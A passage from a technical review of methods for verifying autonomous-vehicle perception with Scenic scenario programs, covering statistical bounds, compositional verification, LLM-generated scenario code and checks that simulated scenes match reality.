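All these methods treat the system as a single black box. If a supplier guarantees a sensor's accuracy in dry weather, the team can't use that guarantee to run fewer tests, and changing one component invalidates all earlier results.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that deals with both problems. The user describes the surroundings in a Scenic program and divides the system into components with defined inputs and outputs. Each component gets one or more contracts. A contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, both written in an extension of linear temporal logic, and a run satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. For a laser distance sensor, A could be "no rain or snow" and G "the reported distance is always within 10 cm of the true one". A run in the rain satisfies this contract whatever the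 sensor does.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence that a contract holds:

| Evidence | What the user supplies | What ScenicProver concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A number of runs or a time budget | A one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound |
| Proof | A proof that the software Lean 4 can check | Probability 1 if the proof passes the check, otherwise 0 |
| Assumption | A probability and a confidence, with a justification | The stated values |

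Tests work for any component that a simulator can run, including a neural network. Proofs work only for simple code without loops, such as a rule that triggers full braking below a certain distance. Assumptions let the user include a manufacturer's specification or test-track results. ScenicProver doesn't verify these assumptions, but it lists them in its final output, an assurance case that shows which evidence supports each conclusion.

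To combine contracts for different components, ScenicProver adds up the ways in which they can fail. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and the other with probability at least p₂, both hold together with probability at least

1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is the union bound, which holds even if the failures are related. The tool multiplies the confidences on the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined confidence of 99.8%. The assumption hardly matters at such high levels, since adding the two risks of error also gives 99.8%.

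### The weak-merge rule

Suppose one contract covers the conditions in which the sensors have a guarantee, and another covers all other conditions. The union bound would count both contracts' failures in full, although only one contract matters in any given scene. Vin and colleagues introduce an operation called weak merge, which combines contracts for different conditions without this overcounting.

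Take two contracts, C₁ with assumption A₁ and guarantee G₁, and C₂ with A₂ and G₂. Their weak merge assumes that A₁ or A₂ holds and guarantees that G₁ or G₂ holds. A run satisfies it in either of these cases:

- A₁ holds and the run satisfies C₁. Then G₁ holds.
- A₁ doesn't hold and the run satisfies C₂. If A₂ holds, so does G₂. If A₂ doesn't hold either, the merged contract has nothing to guarantee.

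No run can fall into both cases, so their probabilities add up. Let a be the probability that A₁ holds, p₁ the bound for C₁ when A₁ holds, and p₂ the bound for C₂ when it doesn't. Then

probability of satisfying the merged contract ≥ a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂

If a proof covers 60% of scenes and tests support a success rate of at least 95% on the rest, the lower bound on the overall success rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 98%.

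This formula requires the exact value of a, which users rarely know. ScenicProver instead draws scenes from the whole program and counts each scene that the proof covers as a pass, without simulating it. It simulates the others, then calculates one Clopper-Pearson bound from the combined count. This saves time only if the tool can determine from the initial scene whether the proof applies. Weather and the width of a car are suitable conditions, but "the ego never brakes hard" is not.

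### Emergency braking and a drone

Vin and colleagues tested their tool on two simulated systems, with eight hours of simulation for each method:

| | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead | Stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, and approach them when far away |
| Share of scenes that the proof covers | 35% | 53% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |
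| Bound from testing the whole space | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Bound from ScenicProver's combined evidence | 94.59% | 99.81% |

The car estimates the distance ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three values. The researchers assumed that the radar is accurate to 10 cm if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three values are accurate to 10 cm, so the median is too. Lean checked the proof of this step.

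Tests of the remaining scenes raised the bound for perception as a whole to 95.59%. The researchers also assumed that the brakes work as specified with probability 99%, so the union bound gives 0.9559 + 0.99 − 1, or 94.59%. The contract assumes that the cars never exceed a speed of 5.4, which means 5.4 m/s (about 19 km/h) if the program uses Scenic's usual units. Runs at higher speeds would satisfy the contract automatically, so the bound provides no evidence about them.

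The drone flies along a wall in the wind in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars. It combines satellite positioning with an estimate from its camera and motion sensors. The proof covers scenes with good satellite reception and limited wind. The drone never failed in simulation, so the formula for clean runs reproduces both bounds. Direct testing completed 1,752 runs, which gives 0.001^(1/1752), or 99.61%. The other method simulated 1,738 runs but could count 3,718 scenes, which gives 99.81%.

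The improvement in the braking study is harder to explain. Both methods used the same scenario program, so their observed perception failure rates should be about equal. Direct testing found 220 failures in 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. The method that used the proof found 197 failures in 5,519 scenes, or 3.6%. The difference is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

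One possible cause is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes violates its assumed guarantee. Direct testing would then find failures in scenes that the other method counts as passes. The two tests may have differed in some other way. Either way, the extra scenes account for little of the improvement. At a failure rate of 3.6%, 3,594 runs would have given a perception bound of about 95.4%, close to the 95.59% from 5,519 scenes and well above the 92.55% from direct testing. A team that relies on a manufacturer's guarantee should simulate a few hundred of the scenes it covers to check that they contain no failures.

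For perception teams, the main limitation is that neither study includes a trained network that processes rendered images. The sensors are error models that add random error to the true distance or position from the simulator. Even the car's camera, which represents a machine-learning system, only adds a little Gaussian noise to the true distance. A real detector usually comes without a guarantee, so the team might have to test it in all conditions and would save much less testing.

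Writing the proofs for the car by hand also took significant time, but Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Using an AI tool doesn't weaken the result, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks every proof.

### Calculating results for whole routes

Long routes are slow to simulate, and different routes often contain the same kinds of road. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, therefore simulate a straight road, a junction, a roundabout and a curve separately, and calculate the results for whole routes from these parts. For a straight road followed by a junction, the method works like this:

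1. Simulate each part many times and save the runs.
2. Turn the specification into a small automaton that remembers what matters. For "no more than one near-stop", it remembers whether the car has already nearly stopped once.
3. Calculate how likely each of these memory states is at the end of the straight road.
4. Reweight the saved junction runs so that their starting positions and speeds match those of cars leaving the straight road.
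5. Add up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy the specification.

Step 4 uses importance sampling again. The researchers estimate the two densities with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed value and adds the curves.

They tried the method on MetaDrive's built-in neural driver, with seven routes and four specifications, or 28 pairs. For comparison, they also simulated every complete route 1,000 times. These are four of the results:

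| Specification | Route | Satisfied, direct simulation | Satisfied, calculated from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than one near-stop | Straight, junction | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| No more than one near-stop | Curve, straight, junction, straight | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| Never slow for more than three steps in a row | Curve, junction, straight, junction, curve | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Steer hard for three steps in a row at some point | Straight, then the other three parts in random order | 31.0% | 42.6% |

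The average difference over all 28 pairs was 3.9 percentage points, and 20 pairs differed by less than 5 points. The largest difference, in the last row, was 11.6 points. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to the starting states. On a complete route, each part begins where the previous one ended, while the saved runs begin from a separate distribution. Reweighting can correct for this only if the two distributions overlap enough. To increase the overlap, the researchers varied the shapes of the junctions and the cars' initial speeds and directions.

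Two of the specifications are prohibitions, one on repeated near-stops and one on long periods of slow driving. On the five routes with a fixed order, the method overestimated the success rate for these two in nine of ten cases, by about 4 points on average. This matters for safety because it understates the risk of failure. The method's estimates also have no confidence intervals, so a team can't use them as bounds. They are better suited to choosing which routes to simulate in full.

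The time savings come mainly from reuse. In 15 minutes, the new method generated on average 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation, because the parts are short. Its estimates were then within 2.9 points of their final values on average, compared with 3.9 for direct simulation. When both methods had the same total computing time for a single route, the new method's figure was 3.8 and direct simulation's was 3.9. The researchers compared each method with its own final values, so these figures don't include any lasting bias in the results.

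The mathematics also assumes that the driver's decisions depend only on the current state. Many perception systems track objects over several frames, so the state would have to include the tracker's memory, which would make the densities in step 4 harder to estimate.

### Replacing the camera and network with a table

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, include a real perception network in their analysis but never run it in a simulation. They replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. For each true state of the vehicle, the table gives the probability of each estimate that the network might return:

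probability of estimate y in state s = images from state s with estimate y / all images from state s

The calculation uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size doesn't matter. The images can come from a simulator or from real cameras.

The researchers applied this to TaxiNet, the Boeing network for taxiing aircraft. They divided the distance from the centreline into five ranges and the heading into three, which gives 15 states. An extra error state covers any aircraft more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. They made separate tables for bright and dark images because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet got the state right in 499 dark images and gave the same wrong heading in 621.

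With the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement, each table becomes a matrix P of probabilities for moving from one state to another in a single time step. Multiplying P by itself 20 times over gives the probabilities after 20 steps, so the calculation needs no random runs. For two such stretches, and an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time, the worst-case error probabilities were:

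| Light | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The last row depends on how many of the images happened to be dark, much as the detector's overall failure rate depended on the share of rain.

Watson and colleagues also derive a bound that needs no weather or light frequencies. If the error probability in each stretch is at most ε, whatever the light, and the aircraft's state at the end of a stretch still meets the conditions for starting the next, then over k stretches in any order it is at most

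1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet in bright or dark conditions, this could be shown with ε = 0.306. The bound on the error probability after ten stretches is then 97%, which is too high to be useful. With bright stretches only, ε can be 0.01, and the bound falls to 9.6%.

The table does not account for correlation between successive errors. If the network is wrong in 10% of images from some state, the model gives ten errors in a row a probability of one in ten billion, because it treats each image as a separate draw. But a shadow or skid mark may cause an error in every frame until the aircraft has passed it. The table also treats all positions within a range as equivalent, and the calculation does not account for the limited number of images behind each entry. The researchers acknowledge that dividing the states into ranges can introduce inaccuracies, and advise readers to take the high error probabilities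 "with a grain of salt".

### Whether a bound on the model applies to the road

Critics can object that all these calculations certify only a model. A bound of 99.81% covers the scenes that the program describes, as the simulator runs them. A real drone may meet gusts, reflections or sensor faults that neither the program nor the simulator includes.

The researchers largely accept this. Vin and colleagues state that their test results are sound for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. As a partial remedy, their assurance case lists every assumption, so a regulator can see which claims depend on a manufacturer's specification and ask for physical tests of them. Watson and colleagues argue that their figures can still show useful trends, such as the danger of dark conditions, and expect more accurate models to give lower error probabilities.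 Pomalapally and colleagues recommend their method mainly for early development, when quick feedback matters more than certification.

These answers are reasonable for a team that compares two versions of a system, because many of the simulator's faults affect both versions. They are weaker when someone quotes the bound as a safety figure. Let d be the largest difference between the probability of any event in simulation and its probability in reality. Then

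real success rate ≥ simulated bound − d

None of the three studies estimates d, but if it were 5 percentage points, the drone's bound of 99.81% would support a real-world success rate of only 94.81%. Further simulation could raise that figure by at most 0.19 points, while halving the simulator's error would raise it by 2.5 points.

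## Checking that a program and its images match what was meant

A bound on a detector's failure rate is of little use if the program describes the wrong scenes or the images carry the wrong labels. Both faults are easy to miss, because a program with the wrong meaning usually runs as smoothly as a correct one. The checks differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest:

| Question | What it takes |
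|---|---|
| Does the program compile? | Seconds |
| Does it produce scenes? | Minutes, mostly without rendering |
| Do the scenes fit the description? | A few hours of a person's time |
| Are the labels right? | Extra renders and manual inspection |
| Do the scenes have counterparts in reality? | A labelled set of real images, or a test track |

### Programs written by language models

The checks matter most when nobody wrote the program by hand. Language models can turn a sentence or a crash report into Scenic code, and three published systems do this in different ways:

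- ScenicNL (2024) starts from crash reports filed in California. It passes the text through several language models, restricts what they can write so that the syntax stays valid, and uses the compiler's error messages to request corrections.
- ChatScene (2024) splits a description into settings, behaviours, geometry and starting positions. For each part, it searches a database for the stored piece of code with the most similar description, then joins the pieces.
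- Chat2Scenic, which Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) introduced, also splits the description but has the model write new code for each part. The prompt includes three similar pieces of existing code and everything the model has written so far, so that later parts fit the earlier ones.

A fourth system, NL2Scenic, adds related examples to the prompt and has the model write the whole program at once. It comes from *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), which compares 13 language models.

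The published success rates measure different things:

| System | Test set | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScenicNL | California crash reports | Correct syntax | 90% |
| ScenicNL, in a later comparison | 100 cases from a crash database | Compiles | About 80% |
| NL2Scenic with GPT-4o | 30 descriptions | Compiles | 87% |
| NL2Scenic with GPT-4o | The same 30 | Produces a simulation | 70% |
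| Chat2Scenic | 123 descriptions | Runs in the simulator | 76% |
| ChatScene, rerun by Gao and colleagues | The same 123 | Runs in the simulator | 30% |
| NL2Scenic, rerun by Gao and colleagues | The same 123 | Runs in the simulator | 16% |

The two ScenicNL results come from Bauerfeind and colleagues' summary of earlier work. Gao and colleagues' "compilation success rate" counts only programs that run in CARLA, which is a harder test than compiling.

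Compiling is a very weak test of a program. Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that a file containing only comments passes. A program can also compile and then fail because it names a car model that the simulator lacks, or because no place on the map meets its requirements. In one study they cite, code from a small model trained specially on Scenic compiled 99.9% of the time but produced a valid simulation only 58.7% of the time.

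NL2Scenic's fall from 70% to 16% shows how much the test set matters. Its own 30 test cases came from the same collection of 146 programs as the examples it retrieves, so the prompt may often have included a program very similar to the correct answer. The 123 descriptions in the Chat2Scenic study come from the CARLA Leaderboard (a driving competition), US crash data and United Nations vehicle regulations. The two tests also used different language models, so the test set may not explain the whole drop. ChatScene may also have been at a disadvantage because its published programs use Scenic 2 syntax, while Gao and colleagues ran their tests with version 3.1.

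### From "it runs" to "it means what was asked"

To measure meaning, Gao and colleagues had a human evaluator compare each working scenario with its description, one layer at a time. For Chat2Scenic, the scores were:

| Layer | Agreement with the description |
|---|---|
| Weather and time of day | 96% |
| Roads | 91% |
| Temporary changes, such as roadworks | 83% |
| Traffic lights and signs | 75% |
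| Vehicles, pedestrians and other objects | 58% |

The average score for a working scenario was 76.12%. Multiplying this by the share that ran gives what the paper calls framework accuracy:

76.42% × 76.12% = 58.17%

ChatScene's figure is 11.0% and NL2Scenic's is 10.9%. This measure is better than the success rate alone, but high road and weather scores can make up for wrong objects. Objects usually matter most for perception tests, and with only the object score, Chat2Scenic's result would be 0.764 × 0.582, or about 44%.

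The meaning score also covers only the programs that ran. One small model produced a single working program out of 123 and scored 100%. A high score can therefore mean that a system handles only the easiest descriptions.

Bauerfeind and colleagues asked 11 researchers to rate simulations from five of the language models they tested against reference scenes. GPT-4o came first with 52.8 points out of 100, while the reference scenes received 93.8. Qwen2.5Coder with 14 billion parameters, a free model small enough to run on a local computer, reached 88% of GPT-4o's score. The five models together earned 67% of the possible points on easy descriptions, 47% on medium ones and 24% on hard ones. Newer models may do better, but the study also showed that ranking any set of models by how many of their programs work can favor worse programs. The smallest of the five produced 21 working simulations,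 many of which left out important objects or added unwanted ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced only 11, most of them simple but of high quality.

Comparing the generated code with a reference program is no substitute for looking at the scenes. The best automatic measure for comparing whole models was edit similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − character changes needed / length of the longer program

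The similarity score had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' scores across the five models, but only 0.26 for individual programs. The correlation for individual programs is low because the formula counts how many characters differ. Changing a gap from 10 m to 100 m adds one character, so in a 600-character program the similarity is still 99.8%.

### Testing a description sentence by sentence

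A description never specifies every detail of a scene. In one of Gao and colleagues' cases, taken from US crash data, a driver watching for other traffic fails to see a pedestrian crossing a multilane road. The description doesn't give the speed, weather or time of day. When Chat2Scenic's confidence that a description specifies the map, weather or vehicle is below 60%, it uses a default, which is Town05 for the map, clear noon for the weather and a Lincoln MKZ for the vehicle. Every image of this accident would then have the same lighting. An evaluator comparing the images with the description would find no error, because the description doesn't rule out noon.

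Another case, from a UN regulation, has a car ahead of the ego swerve into the next lane to avoid a stationary motorcycle or heavy truck. A program that only ever produces the truck runs, looks right in a video and leaves out half the request. The reviewer can catch this by turning each part of the sentence into a condition and checking it on many samples:

- The obstacle's centre lies within, say, 0.3 m of the middle of the lane.
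- Both motorcycles and trucks occur.
- The ego and the car ahead start in the same lane.
- The car ahead leaves the lane before it reaches the obstacle.
- The lane change takes less than a stated time, since "suddenly" needs a number.

The first three need only the initial scenes, so a computer can check a thousand samples without rendering any images. The other two need simulations but still no images. Someone other than the program's author should write the conditions, because an author who misread the description would probably repeat the mistake there. The same applies to a language model that writes both the program and its tests.

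Looking at a few images is still worthwhile, but it misses uncommon faults. If 5% of a program's scenes are wrong, a reviewer must check 59 random scenes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them.

### Labelled cars that nobody can see

Correct scenes can still have wrong labels, especially for hidden objects. Scenic 2 ignored occlusion and counted an object as visible if its bounding box touched the ego's field of view.

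Scenic 2 can accept a scene as one in which the ego can see a car, even if another vehicle hides that car completely. For example, a lorry 2.5 m wide with its rear 10 m in front of the camera hides a strip 2.5 × 20/10 = 5 m wide at a distance of 20 m. If the lorry is tall enough, a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of that strip doesn't appear in the image, but it still passes Scenic 2's check. If a team uses this check to decide which cars to label, and 100 of its 2,000 labelled cars are completely hidden, even a detector that finds every visible car has a recall of only 95%. Training on such labels is worse than testing on them, because it rewards the network for reporting cars where the image shows only a lorry.

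Scenic 3's ray tracing handles the lorry correctly because it counts an object as visible only if at least one ray reaches it unobstructed. It can still miss a thin visible strip that falls between two rays. Rays 0.2 degrees apart are about 17 cm apart at 50 m, so it could miss a 10 cm strip of a car.

Scenic checks visibility by tracing rays, but only objects represented in Scenic can block them. If the simulator's map contains a wall or tree that the simulator library leaves out, Scenic treats a car hidden behind it as visible.

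Fog, glare and darkness are a different kind of problem, because the path to the object is clear and the object is still hard or impossible to see. In fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If V is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, then

contrast at distance d ≈ contrast close up × e^(−3d/V)

With V = 60 m, a car keeps about 37% of its contrast at 20 m, 14% at 40 m and 5% at 60 m, but it passes the ray-tracing test at all three distances. An unlit car at night, or one directly below a low sun, also passes, though its pixels may be indistinguishable from the background.

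The team can handle all of these cases by rendering the scene once with the car and once without it. The simulator's segmentation image shows which pixels belong to the car, and the team compares the brightness and colour of those pixels in the two renders. If they differ by no more than the camera's noise, the image contains no direct evidence of the car. The team can then mark the car as "ignore", so that a detector neither gains nor loses points for it. Deleting the label instead would penalise a detector that finds the car from a faint cue.

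### When the simulator changes the scene

Scenic passes on a scene as a list of values, and the simulator may not do exactly what the list specifies.

Physics can move objects after the program places them. A car placed slightly above the road drops when the simulation starts, and if two collision shapes overlap, the physics engine may push them apart. Labels calculated from Scenic's values then no longer match the objects' positions. If a car seen from behind is 1.8 m wide and slides half a metre sideways, the old and new boxes share 1.3 m of a total width of 2.3 m, an intersection over union of 57%. A perfect detector would fail a test that requires 70%. To avoid this, the team can let the objects settle for a few time steps, then read their positions from the simulator before taking the picture.

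Missing models and unsuitable maps cause other errors. Bauerfeind and colleagues warn that simulator versions and maps can differ in their geometry and object names, which affects where cars can start and how their behaviours run. In their own tests, they fixed the CARLA version, standardised object names and recorded every change of map. A missing model is a worse problem when the interface silently substitutes another one than when it reports an error, so the reviewer should compare the list of models in the simulator with the list in the program.

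The simulator may also ignore a parameter. To check, the team renders one scene with two extreme values, such as clear noon and heavy rain at night, and compares the images. Because some renderers add random noise, it should also render one setting twice. If the images from different settings differ no more than the two images from the same setting, the parameter probably has no effect.

### Finding the same scene in real data

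A scene can fit its description, have perfect labels and still cause a failure that no real camera would. One way to find out is to search for the same situation in real recordings. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, turn a Scenic program into a search query. They search the labels, so the method works for camera images, lidar and radar alike. A simplified program, adapted from theirs, describes a car ahead of the ego and outside any junction:

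```
ego = new Car on road
other = new Car ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
require not (other in intersection)
```

The software checks a labelled real scene against it as follows:

1. It pairs each object in the program with a different real object. The real scene may contain extra objects.
2. It sorts the properties so that each comes after those it depends on. Here the ego's position and direction come before the other car's position.
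3. For each property, a solver determines whether the program could have produced the recorded value. It first asks whether the ego is on a road. If so, it fixes the ego at its recorded position and asks whether any distance from 4 to 10 m would put the other car where the label has it.
4. It checks the requirements.
5. If a step fails, it tries another pairing. The scene matches if at least one pairing passes every step.

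Some properties must be checked together. If a program places two cars relative to the same random `spot` on the kerb, the solver has to find one spot that is consistent with both positions.

The query has to be looser than a program for generating images. For example, `ahead of ego` puts the second car exactly on the ego's centre line, so a real car 10 cm to one side doesn't match. Kim and colleagues suggest adapting the program to allow for noise in the labels. Their test programs let cars deviate from the road's direction by up to 15 degrees and, in one case, shift sideways by up to a metre.

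A query can also be looser than its author expects, because a match means only that the program could produce the scene, however unlikely. A normal distribution has nonzero density at every number, so a gap of `Normal(2, 0.1)` metres matches a real gap of 10 m. To check how often conditions occur, the team has to compare the real and simulated frequencies separately.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 700 images from nuScenes, a public set of driving data, using images from Boston with at most four objects. Three people searched the same images, and a scene counted as a human match only if all three chose it:

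| Scenario | Human matches | Software matches |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in a junction, facing the ego or crossing its path | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the ego's path at a junction | 5 | 7 |
| The ego driving against the traffic, with a vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| A car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The software found every match that people found and 20 more. Twelve of these were correct matches that the people had missed. The other 8 were wrong because nuScenes labelled pedestrians as being in a junction when they were on the pavement beside it. Of the software's 69 matches, 61 (88%) were correct.

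Each search took between 7 and 40 minutes, and all five took between one and three hours of computing time. A person needed about an hour for the same five, but couldn't do this for a million images. The number of ways to pair the program's objects with the scene's is a more serious limit. With eight objects in each, there are up to 8! = 40,320.

The next step is to run the detector on the matching real images and check whether it fails as it did in simulation. The 2021 preprint proposes this test but reports no detector results, so it shows that the search works but not that simulated failures recur in real images. The small number of matches would also limit the test. If a detector got all seven images of crossing vehicles right, its true failure rate on such scenes could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence, even if the images were independent.

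The labels also limit the search. nuScenes labels contain each object's position, direction and type, and the search ignores any property that the labels lack. If a detector failed only on close cars of one model, the search would return close cars of every model, and a good score on them would wrongly suggest that the failure was an artefact of the simulator.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to video. It translates each behaviour into a state machine, which lists what an agent may do next in each situation, and checks whether the recorded actions follow one of the permitted paths for a chosen length of time. In a test with 20 nuScenes videos, the search classified 16 correctly, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5. The four-video lead over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance, and the language models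 received only the images, while the search used the labels. The search's errors came from those labels, which a neural network had partly generated. In one video, the labels showed a car switching from a left turn to a right turn, although it only turned left. This study, too, reports no detector results.

A query for a behaviour can also match videos that don't show it. One of the programs has the ego change lanes when it comes within a random distance, between 1 and 15 m, of a stationary car. If that distance is 5 m, a video in which the ego stops 10 m behind the car still matches, because the ego never gets close enough to have to change lanes. A team that wants only videos with lane changes has to require a lane change in the program.

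### Replaying simulated tests with a real car

When no recording exists, a test track can provide a real-world counterpart to the simulation. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They loaded it into the LGSVL simulator and ran the same driving software, Baidu's Apollo 3.5, in both the simulator and a real Lincoln MKZ.

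In one scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The program varied three quantities: the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs violated it.

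The researchers picked seven of these runs and repeated each several times on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The unsafe simulation result recurred in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), including a collision with the dummy, and the safe result recurred in 14 of 15 (93.3%). If simulation had no bearing on the track results and all runs were independent, at least five of the six unsafe track runs would fall among those eight less than 1% of the time. The simulated runs were therefore a useful guide to which tests to repeat, but the percentages are very uncertain. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 5 out of 8 is 24% to 91%, and even this interval treats repeats of two test cases as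 eight independent tests.

Distances in individual test cases matched poorly between simulation and track. In one case, the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 m on the track. In repeated runs of another, the distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Part of the variation arose because someone had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The researchers had wanted to start it when the car reached a certain distance, but the platform didn't support this, so they rewrote the program to use a delay. Anyone writing a program for track tests should therefore start with the quantities that the track equipment can control.

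Fremont and colleagues also simulated four of the track runs again, using the pedestrian's actual timing. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight slope correctly. Repeated simulations of the same test also differed from each other, but by less than they differed from the track runs.

There is even less evidence about perception. The researchers traced four of the six unsafe track runs to Apollo's planning, one to its prediction of the pedestrian's path, and only one to perception. In that run, which ended in the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The tests therefore support using a scenario program to find dangerous timings, but they are very weak evidence of whether a detector's errors on simulated sensor data recur with real sensors.

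### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who receives a program and a data set can work through these checks in order and stop at the first serious fault:

1. Install the recorded versions of Scenic, the simulator, the simulator library and the map, and compile the program. If nobody recorded the versions, ask for them before going further.
2. Confirm that the data came from this program. Regenerate ten scenes from their recorded random seeds, and check that the scenes in the data set meet the program's requirements.
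3. Draw 1,000 scenes without rendering them. Record the number of attempts per scene and any calls that failed.
4. List everything that the description leaves open and how the program settles it, including defaults from the simulator library or a language model.
5. Turn each part of the description into a condition, and test it on the 1,000 scenes or, for behaviour, on simulated runs.
6. Count the important conditions in the data set. If rain should appear in 10% of 4,000 independent scenes, expect 400, give or take about 38. A count of 300 suggests that a requirement or manual filtering removed rainy scenes.
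7. Compare the positions, models and parameters in the program's output with those in the simulator at the moment of the picture.
8. Draw the labels onto 300 random images and inspect them. If none has an error, the share of faulty images is probably below 1%. Look separately at the smallest, darkest and most hidden objects, since errors are likely to concentrate there.
9. Search a real data set for matching scenes. Report how many there are, which properties the labels lack, and the detector's score on them. If there are none, record the scenario as untested on real data.
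10. For failures that could injure someone, repeat a few unsafe and a few safe cases on a track, several times each, and report every run.
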